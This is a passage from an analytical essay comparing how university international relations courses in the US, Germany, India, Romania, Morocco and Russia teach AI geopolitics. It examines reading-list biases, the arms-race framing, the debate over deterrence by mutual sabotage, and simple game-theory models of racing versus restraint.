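In the session on autonomous weapons, students study a less familiar theory, from a 1998 article by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink on how norms spread. In their account, committed campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once roughly a third of states have accepted it, others follow quickly, partly because they want to be seen as respectable. Eventually people stop questioning the norm.

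According to campaigners, more than 120 governments, well over a third of the UN's 193 members, now support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, yet there is no treaty. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, in which some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For autonomous weapons, these include the United States and Russia. A realist would reply that this supports realism, since the outcome still depends on the strongest military powers. A constructivist could say that even a powerful state may find a weapon harder to use when most of the world condemns it.

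In the postcolonial week, students read Anna Jobin and colleagues' 2019 survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. More than a third of the guidelines came from the United States and Britain, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. It is therefore difficult to call the principles a worldwide consensus, though they might still be good ones. In the feminist week, students read about Poland's refusal in 2020 to accept a joint European Union text on AI and fundamental rights. Poland objected to the phrase "gender equality", so a dispute over that phrase directly affected diplomacy.

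The Marxist week covered companies such as Google, Amazon and Baidu. State laboratories often led research on earlier technologies, but AI's need for data has moved much of the research into these firms. Private companies build most AI systems, and Marxism deals with this more easily than realism does. A student could also use it to ask which companies win contracts when politicians believe they are in an AI arms race.

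The design's weakness is that it pairs each theory with a case that suits it. Realism looks strong when applied to an arms race, as institutionalism does when applied to a new institution. Schopmans partly corrected for this by asking how realists would interpret the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. Realists would probably point out that China never joined. The term paper, which counted for 70 per cent of the grade, also helped because students had to apply one theory to one case and then say what it failed to explain.

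The variety of theories may also be due more to the type of course than to its being taught in Germany. An introductory seminar on IR theory has to cover several schools in any country, whereas MIT's undergraduate course on emerging technology covers the main ones in a single session. One instructor's course cannot represent a nation's teaching in the other countries either.

### American readings in an Indian classroom

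Pooja Arora's *Markets, Models and Militaries* (2026), a course at O.P. Jindal Global University near Delhi, is newer and more practical. It is open to bachelor's and master's students and runs for 60 hours. Four of its 13 teaching weeks (31 per cent) are on AI, compared with 8 to 14 per cent in the American courses on security and rivalry. Arora advertises the course partly as preparation for work with employers who want both technical and political knowledge. Students also learn red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

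Much of the reading list would be familiar to American students. The first week's readings include Farrell and Newman on weaponized interdependence and Jack Levy's 1984 article on the offence-defence balance. Five of the six required texts for the week on AI and militaries are by American authors or public bodies, and the sixth is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written at Oxford.

The American Eric Schmidt is especially prominent. At SAIS, Farrell assigns his testimony to Congress. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report Arora requires, and co-wrote two of the other required texts in the AI weeks, so he had a part in three of the fourteen. Berlin's students read the introduction to the commission's report two months after it appeared. A few people in Washington and Silicon Valley evidently have a large influence on how students in other countries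 first learn about the subject.

Arora's students may read less than the list suggests. It includes three whole books for two weeks of class but gives only one page number for the commission's long report. Measured the same way as those in the American courses, the required readings on AI are about three and a half years old.

The recommended readings on military AI are very different, with four of the six about Israel. These include a book by an Israeli brigadier general on combining human and machine intelligence, and an investigation by Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped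 analysts.

Students who read both would get an officer's argument for speed and a reporter's account of the harm it does to people. They would also see the problem of nominal human control in a real war. But because these texts are optional, a student could finish the week having read only about American strategy and the general dangers of AI.

The readings for the week on governance are divided in the same way. Arora requires a paper on multilateral cooperation, a UN page about its scientific panel on AI and her own chapter on whether the weaponisation of AI could lead to cooperation. She recommends the African Union's AI strategy and two guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Indian material is more prominent elsewhere in the course. Students must read a publication by the Indian government's policy institute in the week on quantum technology and a report on India's space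 economy in the week on commercial space.

### An older imbalance

IR courses relied on Western authors long before they covered AI. *International Relations (IR) Pedagogy, Dialogue and Diversity* (Andrews, 2020) compared graduate syllabuses from 12 leading Western universities and four African ones. Nine of the Western syllabuses covered only Western approaches. European and American theorists also dominated the required readings in the African courses, but three of the four gave as much time to critical theories, such as Marxism and postcolonialism, as to conventional ones.

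This was a small pilot study. Andrews looked for syllabuses at 15 African universities, but many had no suitable course, had no working website or did not reply to email. The African courses he could study may therefore be unusual.

One explanation for the pattern is what Andrews calls academic dependency. Universities in rich countries have more money for research, their scholars fill the leading journals, and instructors elsewhere assign what those journals publish. Andrews cites a 2000 study that found fewer than 12 per cent of contributors to four leading IR journals worked outside the United States. Scholars outside the West may share the preference for Western research. In a 2014 survey, they did not value research from the global South significantly more than Western scholars did.

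Andrews counted only required readings. Using the same method on Arora's syllabus would accurately show what every student has to read, but it would miss the optional African, Southeast Asian and Israeli sources and make the course look more American than it is. Andrews also warns against judging perspective by geography alone, since many critics of Western IR work at Western universities. Sanjay Seth, for example, whose postcolonial critique Berlin's students read, teaches in London.

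The gap is widest for China. In Berlin's two sessions where China was central, all the required readings were by Americans, and Arora's required readings on military AI include nothing written in China. Suitable texts exist in English. In 2020, for example, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister then at Tsinghua University, and the retired American general John Allen published a joint essay on reducing the risks of military AI. Assigning it would show students how an experienced Chinese diplomat makes the case, though it would not give them a neutral account.

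### Romania, Morocco and Russia

For three other courses, only a short description or a catalogue entry is public, so their readings are unknown.

The Romanian course openly adopts the American view. *Security and Technology*, taught at SNSPA, a university of politics and public administration in Bucharest, is subtitled "A US Perspective". It covers AI, cyber security, quantum technology and digital currencies as parts of US strategy. Its main themes include US–China competition, transatlantic cooperation and rivalry with "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to overturn the existing international order. The US government applied this term to China and Russia in its 2017 national security strategy.

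Teaching American policy in Bucharest makes sense because Romanian officials need to understand how American policymakers think. Romania belongs to NATO, borders Ukraine and relies on the United States for much of its security. But the two countries' interests may differ, and students would need other material to see where.

The Moroccan course comes closest to presenting AI from the perspective of the people it is used against. Al Akhawayn University's *The Ideologies & Geopolitics of AI and Technology*, taught by Thomas Willkens in spring 2026, covers AI in war, the surveillance of citizens without their consent, and interference in sovereign states. The course description calls the use of AI in recent wars "a shock to many, but only a continuation of the usual for others". It does not mention the United States, China or an AI race. Students also consider whether AI could help resolve conflicts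 and how it is changing economies and everyday life.

The Russian course, HSE University's *Research Seminar «Artificial Intelligence in International Relations»*, is the one about which least is known. Its entry names the instructor, Anna Sytnik, but gives little detail about the content. The course is an elective for master's students in European and Asian studies, taught in Russian in 2025–26. It has 36 contact hours and carries six European credits, which usually represent 150 to 180 hours of work, so students presumably do most of the work on their own. The title could refer to research on AI's political effects, the use of AI as a research tool, or both. The entry doesn't show whether students learn about AI as a contest between the United States and China.

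### The view from countries that buy AI

The rivalry between the United States and China is prominent in the Romanian course, in Arora's required readings and in one part of the Berlin seminar, but it is missing from the Moroccan description. Students in all four countries are outside this rivalry, though, and their governments face different practical questions from the US government.

Dependence is the clearest example. American courses teach it too. Farrell's students learn how a state can exploit a network that others rely on, but that state is usually the United States. Under the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule, Germany would have had the easiest access to advanced AI chips, while India, Morocco and Romania, an American ally, would have faced limits on how many they could buy. A Romanian student would have had good reason to question the value of the alliance.

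Arora applies the question to India through a fictional scenario in which Sherlock Holmes, working in Delhi, investigates an underwater device that is cutting communication cables in the Bay of Bengal. Share prices fall, shipping falters and submarines lose contact. Students have to work out who gains. A country in India's position suffers the damage whether or not it has a quarrel with the attacker.

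The same shift in viewpoint changes how students read strategic texts. Arora requires *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, which proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. An American student may ask whether the threat would be credible. A student in India or Morocco could also ask what happens to hospitals and banks that rent computing power from the data centre under attack.

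The Moroccan course includes sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs, as a theme because AI can help outsiders interfere. Access to AI models matters too. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised legal questions in the United States, but foreign ministries and universities that had built their work around the withdrawn models first had to deal with losing them overnight because of a decision made in Washington.

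## How do courses weigh rivalry against cooperation?

Instructors can present AI mainly as a contest that their students' country should win, or mainly as a danger that rival countries have to manage together. Reading lists give some evidence of how instructors balance the two views. Recent lists are public for three sessions: Farrell's 2025 week on geopolitics, the Stanford lecture on national security and international governance that Persily and colleagues scheduled for 29 October 2025, and the AI half of MIT's Seminar XXI day in January 2026.

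### What seventeen readings recommend

The table sorts each required reading by its main advice to governments. A reading is about winning if it mainly advises a country on how to gain or keep a lead over a rival. It is about restraint if it mainly advises countries to limit what they do or to accept shared rules. Everything else, including texts that mainly explain something, counts as neither. The brackets show how much each count could change if borderline readings were classified differently.

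| Session | Winning | Restraint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell, 4 readings | 0 (0–3) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (0–2) |
| Stanford, 5 readings | 1 (1–2) | 3 (3) | 1 (0–1) |
| Seminar XXI, 8 readings | 1 (1–4) | 1 (0–2) | 6 (3–7) |
| All 17 readings | 2 (2–9) | 6 (4–7) | 9 (3–10) |

Eight of the seventeen readings are borderline. *Superintelligence Strategy*, on Farrell's list, counts as restraint because its strategy is meant to stop states from seeking dominance, but that strategy relies on threats and includes keeping the United States competitive. A New York Times interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, is also on Farrell's list. It counts as neither because much of it concerns the government's preparations for artificial general intelligence, although Buchanan also defends keeping America ahead. The RAND text on the diffusion framework, assigned at Stanford, explains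 a rule meant to protect the American lead, but arguing for the rule is not its main purpose.

Readings about winning would be a majority only if all seven that might fit that description were counted. The lists are therefore poor evidence that these sessions mainly teach students how their country can win.

The Stanford lecture leans furthest towards cooperation. Two of its three readings on restraint total 116 pages, and the third is a 101-page United Nations report, of which students read at least the executive summary. But all three are about worldwide institutions, and they would be classified as "neither" if only limits between rivals counted. Students also encounter the case for winning two weeks earlier, when Persily and colleagues assign the White House's AI action plan, subtitled "Winning the race".

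Many of Seminar XXI's readings count as neither rivalry nor cooperation because most are introductions to the technology and its military uses. The list includes "The AI Grand Bargain", which proposes a bargain between the US government and American technology companies rather than between countries.

### The case against zero-sum thinking

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned in their 2018 Foreign Affairs essay *Beyond The AI Arms Race* that AI was increasingly discussed as a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Farrell requires the essay, while Persily and colleagues list it as supplementary.

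Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed *AI Superpowers*, a book by Kai-Fu Lee, whose article on China's speed Stanford students read in 2021. Lee thought that most of the difficult research on AI was over, so the advantage would pass to countries with hungry entrepreneurs, plenty of competent engineers and huge amounts of data, all of which China had. The reviewers replied that research was still advancing through many small and medium-sized innovations. They also doubted that data is a general-purpose resource like oil. Records of what Chinese consumers read and buy help a company predict what they will do next, but it is unclear how those records would help an army.

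They also thought Lee took Chinese government plans too much at face value. A Chinese semiconductor fund reported to be $150 billion in size had invested only $12 billion in four years, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017.

The review has held up fairly well, since later language models came from further research and far more computing power, not from data on Chinese shoppers. The essay also quotes Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the best Chinese models were still behind by an average of seven months. Farrell's students can compare Schmidt's forecast with his later advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

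Lee was right, though, that Chinese companies would be serious competitors. This weakens one part of the essay's argument, that exaggerated fear of China was making the conversation more hostile. Somebody who accepted only that part might decide to race once the fear became realistic. The other part is that a country that rushes may field accident-prone weapons or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake, which could hurt it even if it is winning. Zwetsloot and colleagues still wanted the United States to compete, and they supported public money for basic research and action against illicit technology transfer.

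### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts from the belief that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that no rival could resist. Because of the commitment problem, its rivals could not rely on a promise not to use them. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the state's superintelligence project before it was finished, through cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to seek sole control.

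Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives to deterrence. They argue that leaving developers alone would let terrorists obtain dangerous models, that a voluntary halt would be hard to enforce, and that an American project to reach superintelligence first would alarm China and might end with nobody in control of the AI. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and eventually let inspectors check what the data centres are doing.

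Critics have questioned almost every step. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable but AI improves gradually, so a country could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without taking any single step that obviously justified an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also concludes, in *Refining MAIM*, that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that rivals will find it harder to follow each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

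Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable red line, which they call an intelligence recursion: the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They expect the process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, whereas Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

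The power grid example is weaker than it looks. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, and an attack that blacks out a country is easy to notice. The move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them could be harder to notice, because it could be gradual and would mostly happen inside a company's computers.

A second criticism is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anybody, because a state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A further answer is that a mutual halt leaves a state better off than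 sabotage does, because it removes the threat from the rival's programme, while sabotage may also lead to war.

The danger of war also weakens the case for the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war, and the United States could then dismiss their threats. Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to America's efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

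Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, which would make attacking tempting with or without a theory of deterrence. That is a fair reply to critics who offer no alternative. It is less persuasive against Mazarr, whose *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

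In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later divided the prediction into three claims and gave each a probability. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent). The second is that, if China expects this, it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that, if China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives the whole prediction a probability of about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to these personal judgements. Raising each probability by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent.

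Delaney separates this prediction from the question of whether deterrence by sabotage would be desirable. That depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates. People who agree on all the facts about data centres could therefore still favour opposite policies.

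### Two American plans for staying ahead

Persily and colleagues require students to read *The Real AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre summarise the article as describing five races between the United States and China. The countries compete to invent better AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" in which both cut corners on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want them to avoid.

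Kahl and Mitre think the United States has only a narrow lead in invention and a weaker position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and its cheap, adequate systems may appeal to developing countries that American investors neglect. They recommend subsidies for AI in American industry, retraining for workers, and help for poorer countries that want to build on American technology. They also want limited cooperation with China, starting with sharing information on AI accidents and good safety practice.

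Describing the competition as several races is more useful than describing it as one, but some of the races conflict. Strict export controls may protect the lead in invention while pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers. Cooperation on safety also becomes harder if each government suspects the other will use what it learns to catch up. Kahl and Mitre compare the arrangement they want to the guardrails on US-Soviet nuclear competition.

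Kahl soon became more critical of the metaphor. *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl's 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, argues that the two countries are on different technological and strategic paths, so there may be no single winner. It also reports that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent.

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) start from a similar worry about the American lead but concentrate on what the US government and AI companies owe each other. The government would make it easier to build power plants, admit more foreign scientists and help companies keep out foreign spies. Companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and would work with officials on safety tests.

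They support this with figures on what companies cannot provide alone. Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, while China sometimes adds over 90 gigawatts of clean energy capacity in a month. About 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. On military adoption, they note that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany was the first to master it. This supports Ding's view that wide and skilful use matters more than invention.

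Buchanan and Collins write that if a single user could cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation even if it slowed innovation. They do not ask whether a stronger American AI programme would lead China to speed up its own. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026 suggest that a bargain between the government and AI companies would be difficult to keep.

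Buchanan and Collins want to stop Chinese spies from reaching American models. But Delaney points out that supporters of deterrence by mutual sabotage should avoid the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can see what is happening and disrupt a project without missiles. A government can't fully follow both recommendations, but it could compromise by sharing some information about its largest projects while protecting the finished models from theft.

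### When is racing the best choice?

Much of this disagreement is about which game the United States and China are playing. In this example, each country chooses whether to race or hold back. The payoffs in the tables are illustrative, and the American payoff is listed first.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together.

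| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

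If both countries also believe there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster if either races, and a disaster is worth −6 to each, then racing alone is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. Adjusting the other payoffs in the same way makes the game a **stag hunt**.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a small animal alone. A country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, since that gives it 3 rather than 2. It still does better to race if its rival races, because holding back alone would bring the same disaster and lose it the race as well. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 44 per cent likely to do so.

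Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that real competition over AI resembles a stag hunt, because one person's use of a model does not use it up and both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes such as overestimating a threat. This is convincing for commercial and scientific uses. Military advantage is different, because a country is strong only in comparison with its rivals. The two countries could therefore be in a stag hunt over medical AI and a prisoner's dilemma over cyber weapons.

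### What would change the game

In the example, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. Just above that point, at 12 per cent, each country would have to be about 81 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If two countries racing made disaster more likely than one, say 35 per cent instead of 20, holding back would be best whatever the other country did. Racing together would then be worth −1.45, compared with −1.2 for holding back alone.

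A larger prize favours racing. If winning alone were worth 6 instead of 4, racing would again be the best reply to restraint at a 20 per cent risk. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they propose greater resilience as a remedy. If resilience made being left behind worth 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt table when there is no disaster, a country would lose nothing by holding back, even if its rival raced.

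Governments may also come to see caution as an advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) defines success as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that handles those problems well can do better over time than one that is only faster, so it would have reason to be careful even if it did not trust its rival. But this argument applies mainly to accidents that a country can survive and learn from.

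The threat of sabotage could change a prisoner's dilemma as well. If a lone racer had more than a 25 per cent chance of losing its project and getting nothing, its average payoff would fall below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war.

Inspections and other verification mainly affect trust. In a stag hunt, they can be enough by themselves to secure cooperation, because a country that knows its rival is holding back wants to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, countries also need some way to punish cheating. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race permanently once the other cheats. With the numbers above, that threat works if there is at least a one in three chance after each round that another will follow. It fails if one victory would be decisive, since there would be no later round to punish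 the winner.

Students' views on rivalry and cooperation may depend on what they read at the start of term. The courses taught by Farrell and by Persily and colleagues both open with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon speeds up its own development, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI's effects to spread over decades. A student persuaded by *AI as Normal Technology* will see less benefit in being first and less urgency. *AI 2027* could support either rivalry or cooperation, because it makes both the benefit of being first and the danger look larger.

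### Does framing change students' views?

Critics of describing AI development as an arms race often argue that the description can be self-fulfilling. Contributors to the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the economist Diane Coyle. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their warning that the framing can narrow the choices politicians consider, whether or not it is accurate.

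Some journalistic evidence suggests that the language is useful in politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Advocates with different aims use the same story, so some may be using it to sell policies they already wanted. The reporting does not separate the effect of the language from other influences on policy.

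In a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed randomly chosen groups short messages about AI competition with China. Some messages stressed national advantage, and others stressed the dangers of an arms race or people's common humanity. The messages did little to change whether respondents wanted more military AI or more cooperation. This is only indirect evidence about teaching, since a short message is much weaker than a term of reading and discussion, and attitudes may have changed since 2018.

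Comparing students at the end of different courses would not settle the question either, because people who choose a course on great-power competition may already be more worried about China than people who choose one on governance. Instructors could instead randomly assign students to seminar groups with different readings and ask all of them the same questions before and after. But a simple comparison would need about 385 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent. That is far more than take a typical seminar, so several universities would have to run the experiment together.
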